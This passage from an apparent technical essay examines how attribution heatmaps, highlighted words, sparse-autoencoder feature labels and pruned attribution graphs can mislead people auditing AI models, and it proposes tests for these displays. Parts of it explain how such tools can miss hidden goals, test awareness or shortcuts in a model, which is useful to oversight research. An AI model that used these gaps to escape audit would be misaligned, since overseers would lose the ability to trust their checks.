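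However, part of the benefit probably came from placing a visible change of colour at the threshold the students had to find. The diverging map's white midpoint lay near the border between "low" and "normal" stress, and the regions that students missed with this map in 2D were mostly small and close to that midpoint. Attribution maps have a natural threshold at zero, but nobody has established a score above which a model relies too heavily on a hospital marker.

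Colour had no significant effect on the students' confidence, and this result should worry an overseer most. Students using the rainbow colours missed far more regions but felt about as sure that they had found them all. Preference was also a poor guide to accuracy. When Borkin and colleagues interviewed ten doctors and researchers beforehand, all but one liked the rainbow best, mostly because they were used to it and found it attractive.

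### Tasks that suit rainbow maps

Ware, Stone and Szafir complain in *Rainbow Colormaps Are Not All Bad* (2023) that avoiding rainbows has become dogma. Some of the best evidence in favour of rainbow maps comes from *Rainbows Revisited* (Reda and Szafir, 2020), in which 180 people saw sets of four coloured plots and had to pick the odd one out. Three plots came from one statistical model and the fourth from another, but random sampling made all four look slightly different. Participants were right 69.1% of the time with rainbow maps, 66.2% with diverging maps and 63.3% with single-hue maps, where guessing would give 25%.

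Reda and Szafir suspected the rainbow's false borders would also make people see differences that weren't there. They tested this in a second experiment with 60 people, in which half of the sets contained no odd plot. The rainbow did not produce significantly more false alarms than the other maps. The researchers think bands with familiar names, such as "the yellow patch", give people something to compare and remember.

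In *Rainbow Colormaps*, Reda then looked for a drawback. Each set of six plots now contained two odd ones. One differed in its overall pattern, and the other differed only in some small bean-shaped features. When participants using jet correctly picked an odd plot, they chose the one with the different overall pattern 87.2% of the time. With shades of blue, the figure was 50.2%. A follow-up using three colormaps with nearly the same lightness but different numbers of hues gave a similar result, so the variety of hues seems to cause the preference. Participants could choose only one plot, so their preference for the overall pattern doesn't prove that they couldn't see the small features.

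A small metal token on an X-ray is more like one of the beans than like a change in the overall pattern, so an overseer looking for shortcuts in a single map should be wary of jet, even though a rainbow might help someone compare the general shape of many maps. One solution is to offer both kinds of colour map. In Reda's third experiment, participants could switch between a blue one and a blue–orange one. Frequent switchers found the odd plot 63.7% of the time, compared with 38.3% for those who rarely switched. Participants chose whether to switch, and those who switched spent longer on each trial, so some of this gap may reflect effort.

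### Matching the colormap to skewed scores

Most ratings of colormaps ignore the data. Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, argue that this is a mistake, because a reader only sees the colours that the data actually use. For a map with a score $s$ at each point, they measure the visible change around that point as

$$T = v(s)\,\lVert \nabla s\rVert$$

$v(s)$ is how quickly the colormap changes colour near the score $s$, and $\lVert \nabla s\rVert$ is how quickly the score changes across the picture. If most scores fall where $v$ is small, the picture will look flat even if the rest of the colormap is vivid.

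Duan and colleagues applied eight colormaps to nine datasets, including ocean temperatures and artificial patterns. When the data rose evenly from one side to the other, their ranking of the colormaps closely matched a standard ranking that ignores the data. The standard ranking places a diverging map called *spectral* second for how well readers can tell values apart, but on a skewed dataset it ranked much lower.

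They didn't test attribution maps, but the heavy tails of attribution scores create the same problem. On an unclipped scale, the pixels that hold the last quarter of the fireboat's positive attribution all fall in the bottom 4% of the colormap, which is all dark blue in jet. Clipping spreads the scores over more of the colours, so a designer should compare colormaps after choosing the display range.

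A large $T$ means that changes are visible, but people may still misread them. Duan and colleagues compared their measure with an earlier experiment in which people estimated quantities from coloured maps. The colormaps ranked in a broadly similar order in both. But as the maps became more finely detailed, both the measure and people's errors increased.

The researchers also use $T$ to adjust a colormap automatically, giving more of its colours to scores where the picture shows little contrast. For attributions, this would make weak evidence easier to see, but equal steps in colour would no longer represent equal steps in score. A reader could think a marker with a score of 3 is nearly as important as a lung cell with a score of 10. An adjusted colormap therefore needs a numbered colour bar, and the unadjusted version should be available too.

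### Two studies that found no difference

Few experiments have varied the colours of attribution maps. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) did so to test CUE, their model of how people perceive and interpret explanations. They recruited 455 people online and showed each 16 images with heatmaps. Participants judged whether the classifier's prediction was correct, then rated their confidence, effort and efficiency. Everyone saw three colormaps: blue–white–red, a softer blue-to-red map called Coolwarm, and Cividis, a map designed for people with colour-vision deficiency.

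Average accuracy was 51.4%, close to chance, while average confidence was 73%. Labarta and colleagues report no significant difference in accuracy between the colormaps, but the tests they cite compare people with and without visual impairments within each colormap, not the colormaps with each other.

Even a direct comparison would have shown little at this level of accuracy. A bad colormap can only lower people's performance if they can do the task with a good one. The heatmaps may not have contained enough information to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, in which case no choice of colours could have helped. The result therefore doesn't show how much colour matters in tasks that people can do. A more informative experiment would start with a fault that most people can find in at least one version of the display.

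The differences in experience are clearer. The 78 participants who reported a visual impairment, which was colour blindness for 55 of them, were less confident than the others and reported more effort and lower efficiency. Labarta and colleagues measure each gap on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means every unimpaired participant gave a better rating than every impaired one. Across all colormaps, the gaps were between 0.30 and 0.35. The efficiency gap was smaller for blue–white–red (0.25) than for Cividis (0.52), which was designed for accessibility, or Coolwarm (0.69).

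I would not choose a colormap based on these last figures. The paper lists the same group sizes for every colormap, so a larger gap should come with clearly stronger statistical evidence. But the efficiency gap for Cividis is twice as large as for blue–white–red, and the evidence for it is barely stronger. The gaps in confidence and effort are also larger for Cividis, yet the evidence for them is weaker. The impaired group also combined colour blindness with low vision and other conditions, which may need different displays.

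Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, compared two renderings. One laid a semitransparent jet map over the photograph, and the other used no colour but blurred the parts that mattered less to the classifier. Participants had to predict which of two labels the classifier would choose. About 200 people saw each rendering, spread over five conditions with different labels and examples. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups and combined them in their main analysis.

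People who saw maps and well-chosen examples predicted the classifier's choice 55.0% of the time and anticipated 44.0% of its mistakes, compared with 49.8% and 32.5% for those who saw neither. This benefit was small overall, so a difference between jet and blur would have been hard to detect. Finding no significant difference doesn't show that the two are interchangeable, which would require evidence that any difference is too small to matter.

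In an audit, blur preserves the input's natural colours, but it can't show whether a score is positive or negative, and it hides whatever scored low. A hospital marker with a moderate score might become too blurred to read, so the overseer would have trouble recognising it.

### What transparency does to the colours

To show where the scores lie, designers usually make the coloured map partly transparent and place it over the image. As in the recipe from *CHiQPM*, the software mixes each pixel's overlay colour $C$ with its image colour $I$ according to the opacity $\beta$:

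$$D = \beta\, C + (1-\beta)\, I$$

The reader sees $D$, although the score determined only $C$.

Cells 1 and 2 of the X-ray both have a score of 3. Suppose white lettering fills most of cell 1, so its brightness is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, while cell 2 is mostly dark film with a brightness of 0.1. The overlay uses a plain scale from black to white, on which a score of 3 out of 10 has a brightness of 0.3. At an opacity of one half, the display looks like this:

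| Cell | Score | Image brightness | Overlay brightness | Displayed brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, white lettering | 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| 2, dark film | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| 5, dark lung | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 |

Cell 1 is three times as bright as cell 2, although their scores are equal. It is also brighter than cell 5, whose score is more than three times as high. The same thing happens wherever a pale rib crosses dark, air-filled lung.

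For two cells with the same score, the displayed difference is $(1-\beta)$ times the difference in image brightness. Raising the opacity $\beta$ to 0.9 reduces the displayed difference from 0.40 to 0.08, but also makes the anatomy almost invisible.

Blending preserves the overlay's colour better than its brightness, at least on a grey image. If the overlay is pure red at an opacity of one half, cell 1 turns pink and cell 2 turns dark red. In both cells the red channel exceeds the green and blue channels by exactly 0.5, because a grey image adds the same amount to all three. So any tint on an X-ray must come from the overlay, but its lightness depends partly on the X-ray itself. A photograph of skin or a retina has its own colours, so the reader can't rely on the tint either.

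People see fine detail mainly through lightness, which is the part of the map's colour that the underlying image disturbs most. Overlays therefore suit maps of broad regions better than maps that highlight single pixels.

Some displays make the opacity depend on the score, so that a score of zero leaves the image untouched. This removes the tint from irrelevant areas, but a cell can still vanish if the overlay and the image have similar colours. An overlay of colour $C$ and opacity $\beta$ changes a pixel of colour $I$ by $\beta(C-I)$, which is zero when $C$ equals $I$. If a colormap ends in white, the highest scores would therefore be invisible on white lettering.

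### Defensible defaults

The safest default is to show the map beside the image, at full opacity and with a numbered colour bar, and to offer the overlay as an extra view. Readers can then judge the strength of the scores from the separate map and use the overlay to see where they fall on the image. An opacity slider, or a key that turns the overlay on and off, lets readers check whether a bright patch comes from the map or from the image underneath.

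A sequential colormap with steadily rising lightness suits unsigned scores because the scores stay in order even on a greyscale printout. Viridis, which runs from dark purple through green to yellow, is a widely available example. For coarse maps with signed scores, blue–white–red is reasonable, with white fixed at zero and the same range on either side of it. This avoids setting red against green, which many colour-blind people confuse.

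Plain grey is a poor choice beside a medical scan, even though its lightness is easy to control. Most of the doctors and researchers Borkin and colleagues interviewed objected to grey because they take black-and-white pictures for raw scans and use colour to recognise calculated ones.

A colormap of nearly constant lightness may work better than viridis for an overlay. Kovesi found such colormaps almost useless on their own but suitable for colouring shaded relief, where differences in lightness convey the shading. An X-ray also shows its detail through lightness, although none of these studies tested the idea on attribution maps.

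Before adopting a colormap, a designer can try it on Kovesi's test image, a fine ripple on top of a steady ramp. At its strongest, the ripple spans 10% of the data's range. The ripple should be equally visible across the image, and the plain ramp at the bottom should show no bands. If the ripple fades in the part of the scale where most of the attributions lie, the designer should pick another colormap.

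A second colormap is worth offering because different colours bring out different features, but the display should always open with the same one. The caption should name the colormap and give the score at its midpoint and the overlay's opacity. For the eight-cell X-ray, it might read: "Blue–white–red, white at 0, range −10 to 10; overlay opacity 0.5; full-opacity map alongside."

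## Displays of language models: highlighted words, features and graphs

Displays of language models go through much the same processing as image heatmaps. Designers join fragments of text into words and highlight them, choose a few strong examples to represent an internal feature, and prune a graph with millions of links until a person can read it.

### From word pieces to coloured words

Language models process text as tokens, which are often fragments of words, and many attribution methods give each token its own score. Readers want scores for whole words, so the software has to combine the token scores. Suppose the eight scores from the X-ray example belong instead to the eight tokens of a short note, "Northgate: consolidation resolving", which a model has classified as a likely case of pneumonia. Northgate is a hospital, consolidation is a sign of pneumonia, and "resolving" suggests that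 the patient is getting better.

| Token | North | g | ate | : | consolid | ation | resolv | ing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 1 | −4 | 1 |

The software might add up the tokens in each word, average them, or keep the one with the largest magnitude:

| Rule | Northgate | consolidation | resolving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 8 | 11 | −3 |
| Average | 2.7 | 5.5 | −1.5 |
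| Largest magnitude | 3 | 10 | −4 |

If the tint is proportional to the score, the hospital's name is tinted 73% as strongly as "consolidation" under the first rule, 48% under the second and 30% under the third. An overseer would probably notice the shortcut in the first display and could easily overlook it in the last. Only the sum preserves the total of 16. Averaging also makes a word paler if the model splits it into more pieces, even when its total contribution is the same.

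### How people read the colours

Highlighted words can mislead readers even when the colours are correct. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from English reviews, with the words shaded in varying strengths of red. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to a model that was supposedly judging the review's sentiment. The researchers assigned the colours at random and changed them for every participant, so if long words still received higher ratings, the cause had to be the way people read the display.

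The experiment produced 7,500 ratings. The researchers fitted a statistical model that estimates a separate curve for each factor and allows for people who rate everything high or low. They then repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and again in English with real Integrated Gradients scores.

| Factor | Effect on rated importance in the first study | F statistic | Significant again in |
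|---|---|---|---|
| Colour strength | Rises over almost the whole range | 728.9 | Both later studies |
| Word length | Rises up to about 8 characters, then falls | 4.2 | Both later studies |
| Repeated exposure | Rises steadily over the 150 sentences | 2.1 | German study |
| Sentence length | Falls as sentences get longer | 1.8 | German study |

The F statistics measure how strong the evidence for each effect is, not how many points it adds to a rating. Colour strength also had by far the largest effect in the fitted curves, so people mostly read the colours as intended, with some distortion from the other factors. Repeated exposure complicates an audit because a reviewer who works through 150 examples may judge the same shade differently at the end than at the beginning.

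Schuff and colleagues suspect that longer words look more important because their coloured area is larger. They suggest that people are reluctant to give any one word a very high rating in a longer sentence because it contains more shades. In the first study, strongly positive or negative words also received higher ratings, as if people were partly reporting which words would have mattered to them.

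The participants' comments support this. One person couldn't see why a full stop would matter and gave it a 3, "even though the AI coded it as red color". Another saw a faintly tinted surname and assumed the model had probably not noticed it. An overseer who reads a display this way would discount the words that reveal a shortcut, such as a hospital's name or a stray punctuation mark.

The researchers tried two corrections in the study with Integrated Gradients, in which 60 people gave 9,000 ratings. Each participant saw 50 sentences with ordinary colours, 50 with adjusted colours and 50 with bar charts.

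To adjust the colours, the researchers used the statistical model from the first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate. The software then made the overrated words paler and the underrated words darker, in repeated small steps. This removed the effect of repeated exposure but replaced the distortion from word length with a different one that was just as bad. The adjusted colours also raised ratings overall, by 1.11 on the model's underlying scale (standard error 0.25).

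The bar charts put a bar of fixed width above each word, on a scale with a visible top and bottom. They eliminated the effect of word length, as expected if the coloured area caused it, but not the effect of repeated exposure. Neither correction helped with most of the other factors.

Bars seem to me the better choice for an audit because their length stays proportional to the score, whoever reads them. Adjusted colours are a form of cosmetic post-processing that deliberately departs from the scores to give readers the right impression. The adjustment depends on a model of how crowdworkers read restaurant and shop reviews.

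### The influence of neighbouring words

Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, tested whether the colour of one word changes how people judge the next. They used the same rating task with 150 sentences from Wikipedia, and analysed answers from 64 people who saw random colours and 36 who saw SHAP values from a real model. They also distinguished neighbouring words that form a phrase, such as "New" and "York", from those that do not.

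With random colours, a moderately tinted word seemed more important if the word to its left was darker and the two formed a phrase. If the words didn't form a phrase, a darker neighbour on either side made the word seem less important. Only the effect of an unrelated left neighbour was clear (F = 1.50, p = 0.002). The results for a left neighbour in the same phrase (p = 0.038) and an unrelated right neighbour (p = 0.049) barely reached significance. By comparison, F was 581 for colour strength and 16 for word length.

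With SHAP values, the effects within phrases came from the right neighbour instead. The two experiments therefore support the claim that neighbours matter, but a designer couldn't use them to predict which way a particular word will be misread. The effects of word length and repeated exposure are more dependable, because they appeared again in new texts and with both kinds of score.

Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should keep scoring single words. Colouring whole phrases would remove the problem inside a phrase, but the designer would again have to choose between sums and averages. All participants in these studies were laypeople, and none was looking for a fault in a model.

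### What a feature is

Highlighted words show which parts of the input mattered. To see what happened in between, researchers look at the model's internal activity, which at each layer is a long list of numbers for every token. Single numbers in the list are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list $x$ as a combination of a few items from a much larger dictionary:

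$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $f$ is a feature, and its value is the feature's activation, or strength. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and training pushes most of the others to zero while making the reconstruction $\hat x$ as close as possible to $x$. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses an autoencoder that turns 3,584 numbers from the open model Gemma-2-9b into 16,384 features, of which typically fewer than 1% are active at once.

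The autoencoder produces features without labels. A person, or more often another language model, reads some texts on which a feature is active and writes a short label for it. A typical feature display shows the label above a few highlighted texts, often those with the strongest activations.

### Why strong examples look clean

Showing only the strongest examples is a form of thresholding, and it tends to hide the cases that don't fit the label. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature whose strongest activations are all about nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones concern international conflict more broadly. Another feature looks like a Space Shuttle detector at full strength, but at lower strengths it also responds to "shuttle" in texts unrelated to space and to the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise.

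*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the choice of examples affects feature labels. A language model wrote labels for more than 500 features, using either the examples that activated them most strongly or examples from across the whole activation range. A second model, given only the label, then had to pick out the texts that activate the feature. Each test used 100 texts that activate the feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that do not.

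Labels based on the strongest examples were better at ruling out texts without the feature than labels based on the whole range of activations, but they missed more of the texts with it, especially those with weak activations. One feature was labelled "the concept of a buffer", meaning something that separates or protects. The label based on the whole range also covered "buff", "buffs" and Buffy, the television character. The first label was 74% accurate at identifying texts with the feature and the second was 93% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

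Sampling the whole range of strengths doesn't always help. For a feature about food and leftovers, the strongest examples led to a clear label that was right 89% of the time. With the wider sample, the labelling model produced a vague description of prepositions and articles that was right 54% of the time, little better than chance. A display still needs examples from several levels of strength, but the person writing the label may have to start from the strong ones.

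Paulo and colleagues also point out that the problem does not show up if the test uses only strong examples. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, tests each label on ten random texts, the two with the highest activations, and two drawn with probability proportional to activation. The four texts chosen for their activation lean towards strong activations, so a label that fits only those could get a nearly perfect score.

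A feature's label can also fail when the input is reworded. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) studies autoencoders that allow only a fixed number of features to be active at once. A paraphrase may push a feature just below the cutoff and switch it off, even though the meaning is the same. The feature can still look coherent in the examples that activate it most strongly. An overseer who relies on such a feature to detect something like requests for malware would want to test it on several phrasings.

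### Scores that pass noisy features

Nobody can check the labels of thousands of features by hand, so researchers usually rely on automatic scores to decide which labels to trust. Kim, Lee and colleagues tested this practice with three interpretability researchers, who each spent about two hours sorting 16,384 features. The interface showed 20 texts per feature, five from each quarter of the activation range, along with labels from three language models.

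The researchers estimated that 45% to 51% of features were well explained. Another 43% to 46% were noisy, meaning that the texts had no coherent pattern for a label to describe. These percentages are rough because each researcher assigned final categories to only about 100 features by hand, and a classifier used those judgements to categorize all the others. On a reference set of 233 features, the classifier's labels were much less accurate than the manual ones.

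A rule based on automatic scores alone recognised 10% of the noisy features in the reference set and classified 58% of them as well explained. In the researchers' results, between 67% and 87% of the noisy features were recognised, but many labels that the reference set counted as good were also rejected, so overall accuracy was only slightly better than the rule's. These findings suggest that a good score doesn't rule out a noisy feature. The exact rates may not apply elsewhere, because the reference set contains mostly difficult cases and one of the paper's authors made it with help from a language model.

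One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Each feature's label was accurate, and the arbitrary gap in the first was visible only to someone who compared the two displays. An overseer who monitors one feature for a dangerous topic could miss part of the topic because of a similar gap.

The order of presentation mattered too. One researcher read the summary of the machine-written labels before the texts, looked for the pattern it described, and later had to reverse three judgements. The other two read the texts first and didn't have this problem. This is only an anecdote about three people, but putting the examples above the label takes no extra work.

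A summary statistic for the whole dictionary can be as misleading as a label. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied models in which a single direction accounts for up to 99.9% of the variance in internal activity. An autoencoder that captures this direction can miss a third of the remaining variance and lose only about 0.03 percentage points of total variance explained. One dictionary explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. A heatmap has the same problem when the software scales every pixel to the brightest one.

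The dominant direction also distorts rankings of features. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in a second training run on the same model, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. A display of the "top features" would therefore have shown mostly features specific to one run. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of top features that reappeared rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

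### Attribution graphs and the cut-off on influence

A list of active features doesn't show how they combine. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, introduced a way to draw the connections for one prompt as an attribution graph. In one example, a model is given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and continues with "DAG". The graph runs from the words of the prompt, through features such as "say a word starting with D", to the output.

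The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates part of the model's computation instead of reconstructing its activity. Each link from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has a weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The links into a feature add up to its total input, so the weights have a definite meaning, much like attributions that satisfy completeness.

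Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the software prunes the graph. It first takes the absolute value of every link and rescales the links into each node to sum to 1. If $A$ now stands for the table of rescaled links, then the influence of one node on another along paths of any length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

The software ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones that together account for 80% of the total influence. It then keeps the links that carry 98% of the influence among the remaining nodes. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one link in 500.

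Ameisen and colleagues call the 80% cut-off arbitrary. They set the cut-offs by hand to preserve important paths while keeping the graph small enough to read. They also show how one graph changes at different settings. The graph's completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features in the graph rather than from pruned or unexplained sources.

The last two columns of the table apply the same rule to the running example. Eight features link directly to a pneumonia score, and the links have the usual eight values. The three marker features represent the hospital's name.

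| Cut-off | Nodes in Anthropic's graph | Completeness | Marker total in the example | Lung total in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 | 0 | 6 |

In the example, the magnitudes add up to 24. The strongest lung feature has 42% of the influence, the negative one has 17%, and two marker features have 12.5% each. The default setting keeps only one of the two marker features, whichever the software sorts first. At a setting of 0.7, the hospital's name disappears from the graph, although it contributed half of the score. Real graphs have many more nodes, so a single tie matters less, but a shortcut spread over many weak features is always more likely to be dropped than one strong feature.

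*DifFRACT* (2026) traces graphs in image generators using the same default pruning thresholds, 80% and 98%. Pruning did little harm by the paper's own measure. It raised the average share of a target's activity that the graphs failed to account for from 25.1% to 27.7% for one generator and from 60.6% to 62.3% for another. Most of that activity was already unaccounted for before pruning, so an overseer who asks only about the cut-off would miss the larger loss.

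The choice of cut-off can also reverse a comparison between models. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares a standard model with a robust model, which was trained to resist adversarial inputs. It counts how many links each needs to reproduce its own behaviour on a simple language task. To reproduce 70% of the behaviour, the standard model needs fewer links. At 90%, the robust model needs 1,000 links and the standard model 4,000, and at 95% they need 2,000 and 16,000. The paper discounts the result at 70% because neither set of links reproduces the behaviour well at that level. But a report that gave the result at only one level could present either model as simpler.

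The choice of ranking method matters most for small graphs. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) finds that several ways of ranking features give similar results when the graph keeps 400 or more features, but differ when it keeps 200 or fewer, which is the range people can read. The paper also warns against checking a feature by removing it alone, because transcoder features overlap so much that removing any single one usually has no effect. An overseer who removes a suspicious feature and sees no change therefore hasn't shown that it is harmless, since overlapping features may produce the same effect.

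### Merging features by hand

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, so Ameisen and colleagues merge related features into named groups called supernodes. In the acronym example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. They merge these into one supernode because all three matter only for the fact that the word starts with D. This is semantic redistribution applied to features, and the designer again decides which distinctions the reader sees.

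The grouping depends on the point the researchers want to make about a prompt. They tried automatic methods and found none that could produce all the groups they needed. They didn't measure whether the groups are coherent, and leave readers to judge that. In a graph about Michael Jordan, one group contains a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the basketball player. Including it is defensible because it was active on his name in this prompt, but readers can't tell from the group's label that the feature responds more strongly to "synergy".

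The simplified diagrams, which are the easiest to read, also leave out parts of the graph that are necessary but "boring", such as features that merely recognise a maths problem. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain. The completeness score of 0.70 is for a pruned graph, and nobody knows the equivalent score for a diagram with a dozen boxes.

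In the running example, a researcher could put the three marker features in a box labeled "hospital name", which would expose the shortcut. If the box were labeled "document header" instead, the same features would look dull enough to leave out.

Later work tries to make the grouping less subjective. *ADAG* (2026) notes that because earlier grouping was entirely manual, it is unclear what makes a supernode good. It proposes measurable criteria, including that a group shouldn't mix features with opposite effects on the output. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to do the grouping, for 5 to 60 cents per graph. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, the model's groups scored as well as or slightly better than the human ones on two automated measures.

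Automated grouping still involves editorial choices. The language model in this last method is instructed to avoid building groups around uninformative patterns such as punctuation, and to drop groups that seem irrelevant. This makes sense for explaining how a model recalls a capital city, but in an audit it could remove from the display a shortcut that consists of punctuation.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a better check on a group's name. The test is to suppress the features labelled as related to one entity, amplify those labelled as related to another, and compare the effect with that of changing equally influential features chosen without regard to their labels. If the two effects are the same, the labels add no information about the features' effect.

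### What the graphs leave out

A reader can undo the cut-offs and groupings by going back to the full graph, but the full graph is also incomplete.

When the transcoder replaces the corresponding parts of an 18-layer research model, the most likely next word matches the original model's in only about half of the cases tested. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add back the activity that the transcoder misses as error nodes, which makes the output match perfectly. Because this step guarantees the match, the match is not evidence that the features explain the output. Error nodes send influence to other nodes but have no incoming links, so any path traced back to one stops there.

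This matters most on unusual inputs. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a malware request written in scrambled letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

Attention determines which earlier words a language model draws information from. The graphs treat this selection as fixed, so they don't explain it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model answered "B" because of the letter B beside the right date, but not how it identified the right date. The paper calls the graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a more recent survey of the theory and methods, still lists attention as outside the explanation.

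By default, the graph shows only active features. But a model may give a wrong answer because something switched off a feature for "can't answer". Researchers can add such a feature to the graph only if they already suspect it is involved.

Experiments on the original model partly support what remains. Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of actually removing the first feature. *DifFRACT* reports median correlations between 0.57 and 0.69 for a similar test on image generators. These correlations are high enough to help choose which features to investigate, but too low to establish that any particular link is correct.

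Some confirmations are also weaker than they look. If an experiment holds attention fixed, a direct link between two features is nearly certain to pass, because the test repeats the calculation that produced the link. Only effects further along the chain provide a real test. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they usually tried interventions over several ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect. They also found that their predictions became much worse many layers downstream.

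### Using this evidence in a release decision

One claim a developer could support with evidence from inside a model is that a mechanism exists, for example that a certain group of features makes the model refuse dangerous requests. Heavy processing of the display does limited damage to this claim, because someone can suppress the features and see whether the refusals stop. If the refusals stop, it hardly matters that the diagram left out a hundred other nodes.

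A developer may also use a diagram to claim that something is absent, such as a hidden goal or an awareness of being tested. Each kind of processing adds another way to miss it. The relevant features may fall below the cut-off, have labels based on unrepresentative examples, or belong to a group that someone removed as uninteresting. They may act through attention, or the transcoder may never have learned them, in which case their influence is in the error nodes. A diagram that shows no problem is weak evidence of absence unless the developer has shown that the same procedure finds the problem in a model known to have it.

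Auditors use unusual prompts to look for hidden behaviour, but the transcoder is likely to reproduce the model's computation poorly on such prompts. If a graph consists mostly of error nodes, the overseer should treat the test as having produced no result. Recording that nothing suspicious was found would count a failure of the method as evidence in the model's favour.

*Circuit Tracing* documents its processing unusually well. It gives the pruning rule in pseudocode, compares several cut-offs, and links to interactive graphs in which readers can inspect individual features. But as a paper about a research method, it can't show how much such graphs have influenced any decision to release a model. If a release document reproduced only one of the simplified diagrams, its readers would have no completeness score and no way to find out what the researchers had removed.

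## Testing whether a display misleads its readers

A display can misrepresent what the model relies on, or people can misread an accurate display. Testing the display against the model can catch misrepresentation and requires only the raw map, the display software and access to the model. Misreading shows up only when people use the display to make a decision. The tests against the model should come first, since there is little point in recruiting readers for a display that fails them.

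### Comparing the display with the raw map

The cheapest check compares the two maps directly. Coverage shows how much of the attribution is visible, and Spearman's rank correlation shows whether the display keeps the cells in the right order. The tester ranks the cells by score in each map, with tied cells sharing an average rank, and correlates the ranks:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)(q_i-\bar q)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2\;\sum_i (q_i-\bar q)^2}}$$

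Here $r_i$ is a cell's rank in the raw map and $q_i$ its rank in the display. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. For the eight-cell X-ray, the checks give these results:

| Processing | Coverage | Rank correlation | Marker total | Lung total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.00 | 8 | 8 |
| Clipped at 3, signs kept | 100% | 0.98 | 8 | 2 |
| Absolute values | 100% | 0.49 | 8 | 16 |
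| Plain three-cell average | 100% | 0.31 | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| Scores below 5 hidden | 42% | 0.58 | 0 | 10 |
| Lung mask | 67% | 0.48 | 0 | 8 |

A low value in either column is a reason to look closer, but a display with high values can still mislead. Clipping scores almost perfectly on both checks because it hides nothing and barely changes the order, yet it cuts the lung's total to a quarter. The tester should therefore also compare the totals for the regions that matter.

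Cells that are zero in both maps can inflate the rank correlation. Sundararajan and Taly generated pairs of unrelated positive maps and set the same cells to zero in both. With half the cells at zero, the correlation was above 0.8. With 80% at zero, it would be about 0.98. The tester should leave out cells that have to be zero, such as black pixels when the baseline is a black image.

Cosine similarity, another common measure, is unreliable for smooth maps without negative scores. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a paper on explanations built into an image classifier, compares the maps of a trained network with those of the same network after randomisation. The top tenth of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, where chance would give 0.10, yet the maps' cosine similarity was 0.963, close to the maximum of 1.

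It also helps to separate changes in strength from changes in position. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) does this by scaling each map to the same total before measuring how far the attribution has moved. The maps differed mostly in strength for one of the driving systems tested and mostly in position for the others. A display that scales every image separately can show only the differences in position.

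### Varying every setting

If a conclusion depends on one display setting, it reflects that setting rather than the model. To check for this, the tester writes down the conclusion, reruns the display software over the reasonable range of every setting, and records where the conclusion fails.

One example is the claim that the marker contributed at least as much as the lung. The table gives the visible totals for marker and lung in the eight-cell example under 18 combinations of settings. The software handles signs first, then clips the scores, then hides those below a share of the remaining maximum.

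| Signs | No clipping, nothing hidden | No clipping, below 15% hidden | No clipping, below 50% hidden | Clipped at 3, nothing hidden | Clipped at 3, below 15% hidden | Clipped at 3, below 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 8 : 8 | 8 : 6 | 0 : 10 | 8 : 2 | 8 : 2 | 8 : 0 |
| Negatives set to zero | 8 : 12 | 8 : 10 | 0 : 10 | 8 : 5 | 8 : 5 | 8 : 3 |
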